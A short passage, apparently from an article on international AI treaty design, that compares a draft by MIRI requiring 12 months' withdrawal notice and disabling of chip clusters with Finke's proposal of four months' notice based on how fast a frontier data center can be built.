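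Finke would also make it easier to leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how fast an outsider could catch up. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, and members would want to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a country that had started building one. Those terms would make it easier for governments to join, but each would also have to trust the others not to leave as soon as an outsider began to build.
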